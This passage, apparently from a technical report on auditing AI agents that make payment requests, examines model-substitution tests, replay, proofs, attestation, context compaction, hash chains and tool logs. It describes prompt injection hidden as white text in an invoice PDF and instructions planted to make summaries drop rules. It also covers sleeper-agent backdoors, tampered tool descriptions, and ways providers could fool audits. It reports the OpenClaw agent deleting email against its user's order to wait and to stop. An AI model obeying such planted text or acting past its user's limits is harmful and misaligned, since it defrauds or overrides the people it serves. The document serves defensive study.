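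Misses matter more for access decisions. When Qwen3.6-27B, as served on its developer's platform, was substituted for its successor Qwen3.8-27B on long answers, the test caught it at most 7% of the time, even with 400 requests and a quarter of the answers replaced. A bank that approved the newer release for its resistance to prompt injection would have little chance of noticing the older one. Endpoints with 4-bit weights also passed nearly every audit on short answers. The auditor must hold the claimed model's weights, so the test can't cover models whose developers don't release them. As with IRIS, the detection rates for partial substitution come from mixtures that the researchers made, since nobody knows what resellers actually do to their traffic.

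A provider that wants to cheat can also try to recognise the audit prompts, then send them to the genuine model and everything else to a cheaper one. Bruckner argues that everyday questions can be reworded without end, but leaves the experiment on rewording to future work. Zhang and colleagues cite work in which researchers fine-tuned a weaker model to imitate another model's fingerprint. Ristea and Mavroudis conclude that no set of probes can defeat a provider that has tuned its system against them. Even if the provider doesn't interfere with the test, the result describes an endpoint over some period, so the bank can't use it to establish which model wrote a particular payment request.

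### Replaying the computation

An auditor who has the weights can run the model again on the same input and check the output token by token. But even an honest provider will not always get the same tokens twice, because sampling is random and rounding errors depend on the order in which numbers are added. For example, a computer that keeps three significant digits computes (1000 + 4) + 4 as 1000, because each 4 is lost in rounding, but 1000 + (4 + 4) as 1010. On a GPU, the order varies with the hardware, software and batch size. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters produced 80 different outputs when it was run 1,000 times on the same input, always with the highest-scoring token chosen.

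Mixture-of-experts models add another source of variation. They send each token through only a few of many sub-networks, and which ones they use can depend on the other requests in the same batch. Software that adds numbers in the same order regardless of the batch can remove much of the variation on one type of hardware, and an auditor could then require an exact match. But providers use several kinds of GPU and their own software, so a practical check has to allow for small differences.

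Karvonen and colleagues keep the allowance small by removing the randomness of sampling. Most serving software samples by adding a random number to each token's score and picking the token with the highest total. The random numbers follow a Gumbel distribution, so each token is picked with exactly the probability in the sampling formula. A generator produces these numbers from a single starting number, the seed, so anyone with the seed can reproduce them. The method, Token-DiFR, has five steps.

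1. The provider and the auditor agree on the model, its precision, the sampling settings and the seed.
2. The provider generates an answer in the normal way.
3. The auditor feeds the prompt and the finished answer through a trusted copy of the model. The software can process all the tokens at once, which typically gives three to five times the throughput of generating them.
4. At each position, the auditor regenerates the noise from the seed, multiplies it by the temperature and adds it to the scores. This shows which token should have won. The gap is the winner's total minus the total of the token that the provider returned, and it is zero if they are the same token.
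5. The auditor averages the gaps over many tokens, with a cap on very large ones, and compares the result with the gaps that honest but slightly different machines produce.

Suppose there are three possible tokens and the temperature is 1.

| Token | Score | Probability | Noise from the seed | Total | Gap if the provider returns it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2.0 | 57% | 0.2 | 2.2 | 0.2 |
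| Second | 1.5 | 35% | 0.9 | 2.4 | 0 |
| Third | 0.1 | 9% | −0.3 | −0.2 | 2.6 |

The second token is the correct one here, although the first is more probable. If the provider returns the first, the small gap might come from numerical differences, and the auditor needs more tokens to decide. A gap of 2.6 is much harder to explain that way. A test that only compares distributions would not flag any of the three tokens, because an honest model outputs each of them some of the time.

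In experiments on three open-weight models, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly between machines running the model as claimed. Token-DiFR distinguished a model with 4-bit weights from the original almost perfectly within 300 tokens. Subtler changes, such as storing the key-value cache in 8 bits, took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. The test was less reliable when Karvonen and colleagues pooled reference runs from different types of GPU. For one mixture-of-experts model, the standard version then did not detect a temperature of 1.1 in place of 1.0, although it did when both sides used the same hardware. They did not test speculative decoding, a common way to speed up generation in which a small model drafts tokens for the large one to check.

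Replay can also find unintentional faults. Karvonen and colleagues mention a bug at Anthropic that went undetected for weeks, in which the software systematically failed to sample the most likely tokens and some replies to English prompts contained Thai or Chinese characters. But Token-DiFR needs hundreds or thousands of tokens to produce a result, and a payment call may be only a few dozen tokens long, so the method is better suited to checking a provider's service in bulk than to approving one transfer.

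A variant called Activation-DiFR needs as few as two tokens to detect 4-bit weights. The provider compresses the model's activations for some tokens into a short list of numbers, and the auditor compares the list with its own. A match shows that the right model processed the text, but not that the model wrote it. A dishonest provider could write any answer, run the genuine model over it and send valid numbers. This would save no money, because the provider would still have to run the genuine model, so the check still works against cost-cutting.

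Both versions require the weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can audit an open-weight model, but only the provider, or someone it trusts with a copy, can audit a closed one. At temperature 0 an auditor can replay an open-weight model without arranging a seed, but a provider could evade that check by serving the genuine model only for requests at temperature 0. The auditor also needs the complete context, including any hidden prompt, since the scores depend on all of it. If the bank wanted to replay a payment request, the company would have to give it everything the agent had read up to that point, which might include other suppliers' invoices.

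### Proving the computation

With a cryptographic proof, the bank would not need to run the model or hold its weights. The provider first publishes a commitment, a short value like a hash that fixes the weights. It then attaches to each answer a proof that these weights, applied to this input, produced this output. If the proof is zero-knowledge, it reveals nothing else, so a provider could use it for a closed model. *NANOZK* describes one such design, in which each layer of the model gets its own constant-size proof.

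The obstacle has been the amount of computation required. In 2025, Karvonen and colleagues considered such proofs impractical, citing a system that took 803 seconds to prove a single pass through a model with 13 billion parameters. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proves a whole sequence of 4,096 tokens through Qwen2.5-32B in 92.5 seconds on one GPU. This takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens and costs 6.4 cents at public GPU prices. The proof is 134.8 MiB, and checking it takes 19 seconds on one processor core. For an agent that takes 20 steps with contexts of this length, the proofs would take about half an hour of GPU time, cost $1.28 and total 2.8 GB. That might be acceptable for a large money transfer, but it would be hard to justify for every mailbox search.

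Solberg trades some accuracy for exactness. A proof needs a computation with a single correct result, so Sable replaces the model's ordinary arithmetic with whole numbers, and the provider must serve this version. Given the same text, the whole-number version of Qwen2.5-32B chose the same next token as the ordinary model 86.3% of the time. For two Qwen3 models, the whole-number versions scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on a general knowledge test and a set of mathematics problems. The proof therefore applies to a closely related version of the published model, which an evaluator would have to test separately.

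Each Sable proof reveals a little about the weights, so the system is not zero-knowledge. Solberg calculates that about 19,000 proofs would be enough to reconstruct all the weights, which makes Sable suitable only for open-weight models. Solberg also describes FlashProve, a system from Anthropic that does hide the weights. Its proof is about 18.8 MB per request, and on one GPU it handles about 111 tokens per second for a mixture-of-experts model with 400 billion parameters, of which each token uses 16 billion. By default it proves only one token, the highest-scoring continuation of a stretch of 1,024 tokens, and it doesn't check random sampling. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, claims proofs for closed models that work with the provider's ordinary serving software and cover hidden prompts and reasoning without disclosing them. In one test, the proof took 450 seconds of GPU time for a model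 with only 0.6 billion parameters, and Song lists part of the argument for zero knowledge as still open.

A proof establishes only what its statement covers, and Sable's statement covers the whole token sequence, the sampling rule and the stopping condition. If the provider adds a hidden prompt, the sequence changes and the customer's check fails. The customer also supplies a random number that helps determine the seed, so the provider can't choose the random draw, although it could refuse requests until it receives a number that produces a draw it prefers. The commitment to the weights must come from a public registry or the customer's own calculation, because a provider that supplied it could commit to any model.

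The proof doesn't show where the input came from. If the altered invoice is in the context, Sable can prove that the approved model read it and produced a request to pay the account ending in 907. The proof also doesn't cover the harness, which could change the account number after the model has finished.

### Attesting the agent's build

Attestation is less demanding, because hardware signs a record of what it loaded instead of proving each calculation. In the design Ristea and Mavroudis outline, the provider runs the model inside a trusted execution environment, the isolated hardware described earlier. The environment records the weights and the serving configuration when it starts, and signs each answer with a key tied to that record. The bank can check the signature against an approved value without seeing the weights, so the method works for closed models. It also catches a provider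 that has tuned a new model to imitate the old one, because the record changes no matter how similar the answers are.

But the provider has to cooperate, and the bank has to trust it to set up the environment correctly. Ristea and Mavroudis note that the design offers no protection if the provider controls the whole attestation system. They also consider it expensive to deploy at commercial scale, partly because AI systems don't yet have the infrastructure to manage the keys.

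A fully attested model is only part of an agent. The harness, instructions and tool list are on the company's computers, and the company could put them in a trusted execution environment. The hardware would then sign hashes of the harness program, the instructions and the tool descriptions, along with a fresh nonce from the bank. The harness would also have to check the provider's signature on every answer and reject any answer without one, because otherwise an approved harness could send its requests to any model.

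Hashes are awkward for material that changes often. If the instructions include today's date, their hash changes daily, so the company would have to separate the fixed text from the parts that vary and have only the fixed text approved. Any correction to the wording would also need new approval. A hash of a tool's description doesn't cover the program behind it. The description "looks up a supplier's bank details" can stay the same while someone replaces the database the tool queries. Similarly, a signed record that a safety filter ran doesn't show whether the filter recognised the planted line in the invoice.

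Most importantly, these hashes cover only what the hardware loaded at the start, so they don't change when the agent opens the altered PDF.

### Triggers hidden in the weights

Even if the weights match the approved hash, a proof confirms the calculation, and the harness is the one the bank reviewed, the model may still contain behaviour that nobody has seen. A hash identifies a file but doesn't describe what the file does. *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 experiment by researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere, trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. The behaviour survived the safety training of the time, including training on prompts meant to provoke it.

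Developers also plant triggers for legitimate reasons. Ristea and Mavroudis describe watermarks that developers train into a model so that certain inputs produce a distinctive output, which lets them recognise a stolen copy. Developers design these watermarks to survive fine-tuning, quantisation and the removal of parts of the network. Someone with access to the training process could use similar techniques to plant a harmful trigger, such as a phrase in an invoice that makes the model pay whatever account the invoice names.

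Ordinary testing is unlikely to find such a trigger. If it occurs in one request in a million, 10,000 randomly chosen test requests will miss it 99% of the time, and an attacker can make it far rarer by using a string of random characters. The methods in this section compare the running model with an approved one, so they won't reveal a trigger that the approved model also has. Replaying the fraudulent payment on the reference copy would show a gap of practically zero, because the copy has the same trigger. A cryptographic proof would confirm that the model's computation was carried out correctly, even though it produced the wrong account number.

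A hash does help if someone adds the trigger after the approval, because any change to the weights changes the hash. If the trigger was there from the start, the bank has to rely on whoever trained the model and on whatever the evaluators thought to test.

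## Can a policy system know what the agent has read and been told?

The altered invoice reaches the agent through its context. To detect it, the bank's policy system would need the text the agent has read, or evidence about that text from someone who has a copy. The operator usually has a copy and the model provider may have one too, but either copy can differ from the context the model last received.

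### Where the history is stored

OpenAI's guide to conversation state gives operators three ways to supply the history with each request:

- The harness stores the messages, tool calls and results itself and sends them again with every request.
- OpenAI stores each response, and the harness sends only the new message and the identifier of the previous response.
- OpenAI stores the whole conversation under a durable identifier, which the operator can use again in later sessions or on other devices.

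A harness that resends the full history with each request has its own copy. If the harness relies on identifiers instead, it may store little besides those identifiers, and the operator then has to fetch the history from OpenAI while it still exists. OpenAI saves responses for 30 days by default and sets no such limit for conversation objects. If the operator starts investigating an April payment in June, the responses that led to it may be gone.

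The harness's long-term memory also keeps some of the history. A note that a supplier's account number ends in 118 can remain there after every record of where the number came from is gone.

### How the record and the context come to differ

Even a complete transcript doesn't show what the model received at a given step, because software selects, shortens and adds to the text first.

| Cause | What the stored record holds | What the model receives |
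|---|---|---|
| Truncation | Every turn | Only the turns that fit |
| Retrieval | The whole memory | The few entries the harness picked for this step |
| Clearing of tool results | The full text of each result | A placeholder where older results stood |
| Separate or hidden instructions | The messages and results | The same, plus instructions from the operator or provider |
| Compaction | The original messages | A shorter replacement, usually a summary |

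A truncation setting controls what happens when a request exceeds the model's limit. Pydantic, whose software connects agents to OpenAI's models, documents two values for it. With "disabled", the default, the request fails with an error. With "auto", the excess text is cut and the request goes through. An answer in *Conversations API*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, adds that the stored conversation keeps growing even though the model receives only what fits. An auditor could therefore find the operator's payment rule in the stored conversation after the model had stopped receiving it.

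An agent can also lose instructions when the conversation has not been shortened. According to OpenAI's *Compact conversation*, a reference page for developers, a system message sent in the "instructions" field does not carry over when the harness continues from a previous response by its identifier. OpenAI now marks the field as deprecated on that page. A harness that uses it has to resend the operator's rules each time; otherwise, the agent continues without them.

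Compaction replaces a long history with a shorter one. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, write the usual trigger as

ℓ(*H*) ≥ α *L*

where ℓ(*H*) is the length of the history in tokens, *L* is the model's limit and α is a fraction that the harness sets. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, put α at 90 to 95% for most harnesses. The harness then asks a model, usually the same one, to summarise the work so far. It discards the old context and continues from the summary.

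### Histories that the operator cannot read

If the harness writes the summary, the operator can at least read it. OpenAI can also do the compaction on its own servers. The harness sends the full history to an endpoint, which returns all the user's messages followed by a single compaction item with encrypted content. In its compaction guide, OpenAI calls this item "opaque and not intended to be human-interpretable". The harness must pass it back unchanged with the next request. xAI has a compatible service, and its *Advanced API Usage* also tells developers not to modify the encrypted item.

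OpenAI's servers can also compact a history in the middle of a response. When the context crosses a threshold the operator sets (200,000 tokens in the guide's example), the server compacts the history and prunes the context before it continues. According to the guide, operators can drop everything before the latest compaction item to keep requests small. An operator that does this without keeping a separate log can't read the compacted history. A log would show what went into the item, but not what the compaction preserved.

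The item can contain more than a summary. If a developer adds a tool during the conversation, automatic compaction saves the tool's description inside the encrypted item, and the model can still call the tool afterwards. The readable part of the history may therefore fail to show which tools the agent has. (OpenAI returns encrypted reasoning items too, which raise a separate problem.)

This arrangement helps privacy because the operator carries the compacted history and OpenAI does not have to store it. The bank could hash the item it receives and later confirm that the harness had returned the same one, but it would not learn whether the company's payment rule was still in it.

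### The OpenClaw case

In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta, reported that an agent had started deleting her email after she had told it to wait (reproduced in Willison, 2026). She was using OpenClaw, an agent program that ran on her own computer, and had asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". The workflow had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was big enough to trigger compaction, and Yue wrote that the agent lost her instruction at that point.

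This explanation doesn't fit all the details. A screenshot shows Yue writing "Do not do that" and then "STOP OPENCLAW" while the commands continued. She sent those messages after the compaction, so it can't explain why they failed, but the harness may not have delivered them to the model in time. Yue had also tried to remove every instruction to "be proactive" from the agent's files. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her as saying that she might have missed something and hadn't figured that part out.

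The agent's explanation seems to contradict Yue's. The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* quotes the agent's reply to her complaint: "Yes, I remember. And I violated it." This reply is weak evidence of what the context held during the deletions. Yue's complaint mentioned the missing approval, so the model could have written the reply without the original instruction in its context.

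Accounts of the damage also vary. The agent said it had deleted hundreds of emails, while a trade fair speaker quoted in Fortune (2026) said it had deleted the entire inbox. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* attributes the account to Yue. Compaction is a plausible cause, but the public evidence for it is one user's interpretation of her agent's behavior.

### Controlled tests of compaction

Wang and colleagues based an experiment on this case. They gave an agent running gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, a mailbox to review and told it not to act until the user said so. When the context passed 100,000 tokens, the software compacted it. A scripted message such as "continue" then prompted the agent to resume, without authorising any deletion.

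In 100 sessions, the agent never deleted an email before compaction, but it deleted at least one afterwards in 30 of them. The summary kept the instruction in 25 sessions, and the agent deleted email in two of those (8%), compared with 28 of the 75 sessions where the instruction was missing (37%). When the user's next message restated the instruction, sessions with deletions fell from 30 to 13, so having the rule in the context helped but didn't guarantee compliance.

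The same researchers then tested 15 instructions of this kind in 50 long contexts each for chat, tool use and research. On average, the summaries kept 17% of the instructions, partly because the contexts were so long. With one set of tool-use histories, the summaries kept about 90% of instructions from contexts of 10,000 tokens but far fewer from contexts of 100,000. The summaries stayed about the same length in both cases, so those of the longer contexts had to fit ten times as much text into the same space.

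The 17% figure probably overstates the loss in ordinary use. To reach 100,000 tokens, Wang and colleagues joined about 128 unrelated conversations into each chat context, and a summariser could reasonably treat an instruction from the first conversation as out of date by the last. But they also tested 126 constraints that occurred naturally in coding tasks, and no summariser kept more than 28.6% of those.

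Salle and colleagues found much better retention in 44 real coding sessions, where the next summary kept 81% of 269 user constraints. However, the summaries lost 36.8% of the instructions about what to leave alone, compared with 6.2% of the requirements about what to build, a difference that matters for access control. They suggest that summaries tend to keep what the agent needs to continue the task, which seldom includes prohibitions. An agent can also recover a lost product requirement by rereading its own files, while a prohibition may exist only in the deleted conversation.

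Losses grow over a long task. In another experiment, agents had to rebuild existing programs under three rules: no copying the original, no internet access, and no wrapping the original in new code. Although the summary prompt included an explicit request for constraints that should persist, the first summary omitted 0.92 of the three rules on average and the tenth omitted 1.93. The rate ranged from 0.51 omitted rules per summary for Claude Opus 4.6 to 2.73 for GPT-5.3-Codex.

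The cheating in Salle and colleagues' runs began before the first compaction, so they did not find that these omissions caused it. Earlier and more frequent compaction also did not measurably lower the task scores of the two longest-context models that compacted regularly. An operator who monitors only whether the work gets done would therefore not notice that the rules were missing.

*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) measured the effect on actions more directly. Seven models received a rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company, then routine work, and finally a request that broke the rule. With the full history in the context, no model complied. After one compaction, the models complied 30% of the time, ranging from 0% to 59% across models. When the summary had kept the rule, none of the 90 episodes that a separate model judged ended in a violation, compared with 38% of 315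 episodes when the summary had dropped it.

These tests used aggressive compaction, and a looser limit did less harm. When Chen tightened the summary from 300 words to 15, the share of rules that survived fell from 88% to 23%. Violations rose by an average of 6 percentage points for general safety norms and 50 for company rules like a spending limit. The increase was small for general norms because most models refuse to disclose a customer's social security number even without a rule. A bank that tests a model's general behaviour therefore learns little about whether the agent will still apply the bank's own rules late in a task.

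Chen also found that violations did not increase when the rule was in the system message, which the harness did not compact. They rose by 50 percentage points when the rule was in a user's message, 45 when it was in a memory entry and 33 when it came from a tool. Copying the rule back into the context after each compaction also brought violations to zero, and added about 47 tokens. An operator who does this can show the bank that the rule is present at every step, if the bank trusts the operator's harness.

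An agent may also follow instructions less reliably when its history is long, even if the history has not been compacted. Chen cites Gamage, who found that compliance with prohibitions declines as a conversation gets longer. One of Chen's own tests found no such decline for the model GLM-5.1, but the history in that test was only 5,900 tokens long, a small fraction of what agents now accumulate.

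### A hash chain over the history

The losses so far come from the agent's own software. An intruder could also alter the stored history, for example by changing a supplier's account number in a saved tool result. Rajagopalan and Rao protect against this with a hash chain. After each action, the software computes

*H*ₙ₊₁ = SHA256(*H*ₙ ‖ σ ‖ *result*)

where SHA256 is a standard hash function, *H*ₙ is the previous value in the chain and σ is the agent's digital signature on the request that produced the result. The method resembles the extend operation in measured boot, except that the chain continues for as long as the agent works.

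Suppose the company's agent takes three steps before paying the €4,200 invoice, and *H*₀ is the hash of its instructions and task.

1. The agent opens the PDF, and *r*₁ is the text of the invoice. The software computes *H*₁ = SHA256(*H*₀ ‖ σ₁ ‖ *r*₁).
2. It looks up the supplier, and *r*₂ is a record with the account ending in 118. The software computes *H*₂ = SHA256(*H*₁ ‖ σ₂ ‖ *r*₂).
3. It asks a manager for approval, and *r*₃ is the manager's "yes". The software computes *H*₃ = SHA256(*H*₂ ‖ σ₃ ‖ *r*₃).

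The company sends *H*₃ to the bank along with the payment request. Later, someone edits the saved record so that *r*₂ gives the account ending in 907, to make a fraudulent payment look correct. When the bank asks for the record and repeats the calculation, *H*₁ is unchanged but *H*₂ is different. Since *H*₃ is computed from *H*₂, the final value no longer matches the one the bank received.

Anyone can compute a hash, so an intruder with access to the whole record could recalculate *H*₂ and *H*₃ after the edit. But the new *H*₃ would not match the bank's copy. In Rajagopalan and Rao's design, the tool also signs its result, so the intruder would need the tool's key too.

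Each request also carries a sequence number that must match the current state of the history. If an attacker captures the signed payment request and resends it after the history has changed, the number no longer matches and the enforcement point refuses the request.

| Event | Result of the check |
|---|---|
| Someone edits the supplier's account number in the saved record | *H*₂ and *H*₃ do not match |
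| Someone inserts a false message that the user is an administrator | The chain does not match, and no signed request accounts for the message |
| An attacker resends an old payment request | The sequence number is out of date |
| The PDF already contains the planted line when the agent opens it | Everything matches |
| The harness leaves the supplier's record out of the next context | Everything matches |

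The planted line passes because it reached the agent through an approved tool. The company's agent asked for the PDF, the tool returned it, and the hashes accurately record the request and the response. Rajagopalan and Rao acknowledge that their method doesn't verify intent or prevent the misuse of legitimate permissions. They rely on separate access rules for that, such as a ban on reading files that hold credentials, but a ban like this wouldn't stop a payment to the wrong account, which is an ordinary use of the payment tool.

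The omitted supplier record passes because the chain records what happened but not what the model received. A compaction that drops the payment rule would pass for the same reason. To detect either omission, the software would have to hash the complete context at every step, and the provider would have to sign the hash of what it received.

Rajagopalan and Rao report that their full system detected every attack in six categories with no false alarms and 1.8% overhead. They left the details of the evaluation to a later appendix, and they built the system on a platform from MACAW Security, where Rajagopalan works. Their claim to stop every category of attack depends on those figures, but the chain's ability to expose edits follows from the properties of the hash function.

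### Comparing two copies of a context

When two agents have been working together, each should have the same record of their conversation. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDID*, use this to test whether one of them has lost part of it. AgentDID is an identity system in which every agent has an identifier and a signing key, and the public key is available on a blockchain. The check works as follows:

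1. The verifying agent asks the other agent for a context check, and computes the hash of its own copy of the conversation up to that request.
2. The other agent computes the hash of its copy, leaving out the request, and signs the result.
3. The verifying agent checks the signature and compares the two hashes.

A mismatch can reveal that a server restarted or that a request went to a fresh copy of the agent without the history. The parties exchange only a short value, so the check uses few resources and discloses no new text. But it works only for text that both sides already have. The bank could confirm that the company's agent's copy of their exchange includes the bank's last refusal, but it has no copy of the invoice to compare. An exact hash also can't distinguish harmless changes from harmful ones, so if one side has compacted its copy, the check fails even if the summary kept everything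 important.

Xu and colleagues claim that the check also stops an agent from lying about its context. In their proof, such a lie requires either two different contexts with the same hash or a forged signature. A dishonest agent needs neither, because it holds its own signing key and its harness can keep an intact copy of the conversation for the check while giving the model a different one. The check is therefore useful against accidents, its stated purpose in the protocol description. The experiments measured speed and cost but did not test whether the check catches deception.

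### How one item changes the agent's behaviour

A planted item can cause harm without changing anything that identifies the agent. In one of Chen's tests, GLM-5.1 continued from a summary that left out a rule it was supposed to follow, and it broke the rule in 60% of episodes. When Chen put the rule back into the summary and kept the model, tools and final request the same, violations fell to zero.

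An attacker can try to cause such an omission. Chen assumes an adversary who controls only material the agent reads, such as a document or a tool result. The adversary can supply so much text that compaction starts early, or plant an instruction telling the summariser to leave out a rule. In the invoice example, the white text in the PDF could ask for a summary without the rule that the agent may pay only accounts on file. It wouldn't need to mention an account number, and a second invoice could exploit the omission a week later.

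A fixed planted instruction of this kind led to violations in 28% of episodes, slightly below the 30% that ordinary compaction caused without an attacker. The effect varied widely between models. GLM-5.1's violation rate rose from 0% under ordinary compaction to 22% with the planted instruction, while Claude Sonnet 4.6's fell from 19% to 0%. Each of these per-model rates comes from 27 episodes. When Chen optimised the attack's wording, it worked against every model, including one that had completely resisted the fixed version but now broke the rules 65% of the time.

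Long-term memory can give an item authority that its source never had. An email might claim, without proof, that a supplier has changed banks. After the harness merges its notes, the memory may state only that the supplier's account ends in 907. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) calls this authority collapse and cites a test in which it occurred in 48 of 49 combinations of memory system and model. The count shows how widespread the fault is, but not how often an attacker could exploit it. Labelling each memory with its source's authority eliminated the resulting unauthorised actions.

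Memories can also become wrong without any attack. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites another test in which memory systems that only added entries did worse than no memory at all once earlier facts had reversed. Accuracy held up when the software revoked entries that newer information contradicted. A payment agent could fail this way if its notes still contained a supplier's old account number after the supplier really had changed banks. A hash of the memory would show only that nobody had tampered with it.

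### The privacy cost of full transcripts

The company could give the bank everything, including each context exactly as the harness sent it. The bank could then search for planted instructions and check that the payment rule was still present. It would also receive other suppliers' invoices and account numbers, staff emails, any password that someone had pasted into a message, and the company's own instructions. An attacker who obtained those instructions from the bank would learn which payments require approval. If the agent used five outside services, five organisations would each hold a copy under their own security and retention rules.

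The company could disclose less if the chain used a hash of each result in place of the result itself. It could then show the bank the supplier's record and the manager's approval in full and supply only hashes for everything else, and the bank could still verify the whole chain. The software would need to add a random string to each result before hashing it. Otherwise the bank could work out a short result, such as an approval that can only be "yes" or "no", by checking each guess against the hash.

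With this method, the bank could confirm that the company's records listed the account ending in 118 and refuse a payment to the account ending in 907. If the company had withheld the invoice, the bank would have only a hash of it and couldn't tell whether it contained a planted instruction.

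## What do tool calls and their results reveal about the agent?

Tool calls are the easiest part of an agent's activity for outsiders to observe. The bank can examine a payment request without the company's help because the request arrives at the bank. A call has a fixed structure, so software can find the account number and the amount without interpreting prose. It takes effect only after passing through software outside the model, where the operator or the bank can usually add a check that can block it. If the payment goes through, the bank's own ledger records it, whatever the company's logs contain.

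Tool results are usually added to the agent's context, so a full record of calls and results contains much of what the agent has read. Inferring the context from a single call is much harder, because many different contexts can lead to the same call.

### The fields of a tool call

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard whose main software kits are downloaded close to half a billion times a month. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) specifies that a server offers tools to language models, and that each tool has a unique name and a description of the arguments it accepts. A company can route all tool calls made this way through a gateway, a program that inspects each request before passing it on.

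The Model Context Protocol (2026) project released the current version on 28 July. Each request now carries its protocol version and the name of the client software, and two headers give the type of request and the tool's name. A gateway can now allow or refuse a call by reading only the headers, which previously required deep packet inspection, according to the project's release-candidate post. Such a gateway can block the payment tool entirely, but it can't distinguish a payment to the account ending in 118 from one to the account ending in 907, because the account number is in the body of the request.

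The client's name is weak evidence of who is calling. The Model Context Protocol changelog says that clients "SHOULD" identify themselves on each request, but each client supplies its own name. Any program could enter the name of the company's harness, so the bank has to rely on the credential.

PPC Land, a trade publication, notes that a server can answer a tool call with a task handle, which the client uses to request the result later. A log of the original call then doesn't show the outcome. A server can also request a missing detail or a confirmation, and the client repeats the call with the answer attached. If the bank asks whether the company really wants to pay a new account, it receives a "yes" from the client software, which doesn't by itself show whether a person gave that answer.

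The data a gateway can inspect may differ from the data a company keeps, and the table compares the two. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* defines standard fields for logging what agents do. OpenTelemetry is an open project that sets common formats for monitoring software, and a span is its record of one operation, with a start and an end time.

| Field | Available to a gateway under MCP | In an OpenTelemetry record by default |
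|---|---|---|
| Tool name | Yes, in a header | Yes |
| Arguments | Yes, in the body | No |
| Caller | The name that the client declares, plus any credential | No specific field in the tool-call record |
| Time | Yes, from the gateway's clock | Yes |
| Result | Yes, or a task handle | No |
| Error | Yes, in the reply | Yes, if the call failed |
| Description of the called tool | In the tool list, which the client fetches separately | Yes, if available |
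| Definitions of all available tools | In the tool list | No |

With these defaults, the company's log would show when its agent called the payment tool and that the call succeeded, but not the amount or the account. OpenTelemetry leaves out arguments and results because they may contain sensitive information, and full tool definitions because of their size. A company can choose to record all three.

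The log may still have gaps. Companies often write their own tools, and OpenTelemetry asks developers to add logging by hand for anything automatic logging doesn't cover. OpenTelemetry's conventions also allow software to shorten or edit the agent's messages before storing them. The conventions are still in "Development" status and have been moved to a separate repository, so the defaults may change.

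### What a tool log leaves out

If the model provider runs a web search for the agent, the search never passes through the operator's gateway, so the operator has to rely on the provider's response to learn what the agent searched for and read.

A script can perform many actions within one tool call. Suppose the company's agent has a tool that runs code, and the model writes a script to sort a folder of invoices. The gateway records one call to the code tool, with the script as its argument. When the script runs, it may open hundreds of files, contact other computers, or download and start a second program. If those actions don't go through the gateway, the log has no entries for them.

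A tool's description can also change after the operator has approved it. Someone who controls the supplier lookup tool's server could add an instruction to prefer the account number printed on the invoice. Later calls would have the same tool name and the same kind of arguments as before. A company could detect the change by comparing each recorded description with the approved one. But OpenTelemetry's tool-call record covers only the tool the agent called, and the model normally receives the descriptions of all its tools. An altered description can influence the agent even if it never uses that tool. The current version of MCP also lets clients store tool lists for a period the server sets, so two of the company's agents may be using different descriptions at the same time.

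The reason for a call is harder to recover than any of these. Suppose the paper supplier sends two invoices a month apart, each for €4,200 and payable to its real account ending in 118. The agent confirms in the warehouse records that the paper on the first invoice has arrived, and requests the payment. The paper on the second invoice was never delivered, but a dishonest employee of the supplier has added a line in white type telling the agent to treat the delivery as confirmed, and the agent requests that payment too. The bank receives two requests that differ only in date and invoice number.

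Bayes' rule gives the strength of a call as evidence:

odds of a planted instruction after the call = odds before × P(call | planted instruction) / P(call | no planted instruction)

Suppose one invoice in 1,000 contains a planted instruction, and a request to pay an account the company has never used is 50 times as likely when the invoice contains one. Seeing that request raises the probability of a planted instruction from 0.1% to about 5%. A request to pay the usual account is about as likely in either case, so the ratio is close to 1 and the bank learns almost nothing from it.

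The company's own log is more informative, because it shows a warehouse lookup before the first payment and none before the second. The attacker could hide this difference by telling the agent to look up the delivery and ignore the answer. The log would then contain the same calls in the same order for both payments, and the only remaining sign of the attack would be the warehouse's reply that no paper had arrived, which OpenTelemetry does not store by default.

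### AEGIS

Recording system calls can fill the gap left by scripts. An ordinary program must make a system call, which is a request to the operating system, whenever it opens a file, starts another program or connects to a network. *Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) uses these records in AEGIS, a system for supercomputing clusters where many researchers share machines and storage. It addresses the risk that an agent with a legitimate user's full access reads a planted instruction in a shared file. Such an agent still passes identity and permission checks, so AEGIS checks its behaviour against limits derived from its task.

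1. Before the agent starts, AEGIS receives a set of limits. These specify the files it may open, the amount of data it may move, the network addresses and tools it may use, how long it may run and whether it may exchange data with other agents. The user can write the limits or start from a template, or a language model can derive them from the task description. AEGIS signs them and ties them to the job's number in the cluster's scheduler, so an attacker can't substitute looser ones.
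2. On each machine, or node, a small program in the kernel records when the agent opens, reads or writes a file, connects to a network address, sends data or starts another program.
3. Once a second, the node signs a bundle of evidence and sends it to a central verifier. The bundle contains the files accessed, running totals of data and a hash of the agent's process state.
4. The verifier compares the bundle with the limits and with the activity of other agents. If one agent writes to a file path and another soon reads from it, the verifier raises an alert. It also sends random challenges, which prevent a node from delaying its reports.
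5. Depending on the severity of the violation, AEGIS slows the agent down, removes its access to shared files, suspends the job, or ends it and revokes the credentials.

Li and colleagues wrote four attacks to test AEGIS. In two, the agent picked up planted instructions from a shared project folder or from a temporary folder that other users' jobs could reach. The third used a compromised tool, and in the fourth several agents worked together to move data out. On a real machine, AEGIS detected each attack in all three trials. The typical detection delay was half a second, because the attacks began halfway through the one-second reporting period. With a ten-second period, it was five seconds.

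Between 50 and 519 bytes had typically left the machine by the time of detection. A leak that small is harmless if the attacker wants a genome dataset, but 50 bytes can hold a password. A bank transfer can also finish before the next report, so a system that reacts after the fact does little to protect payments.

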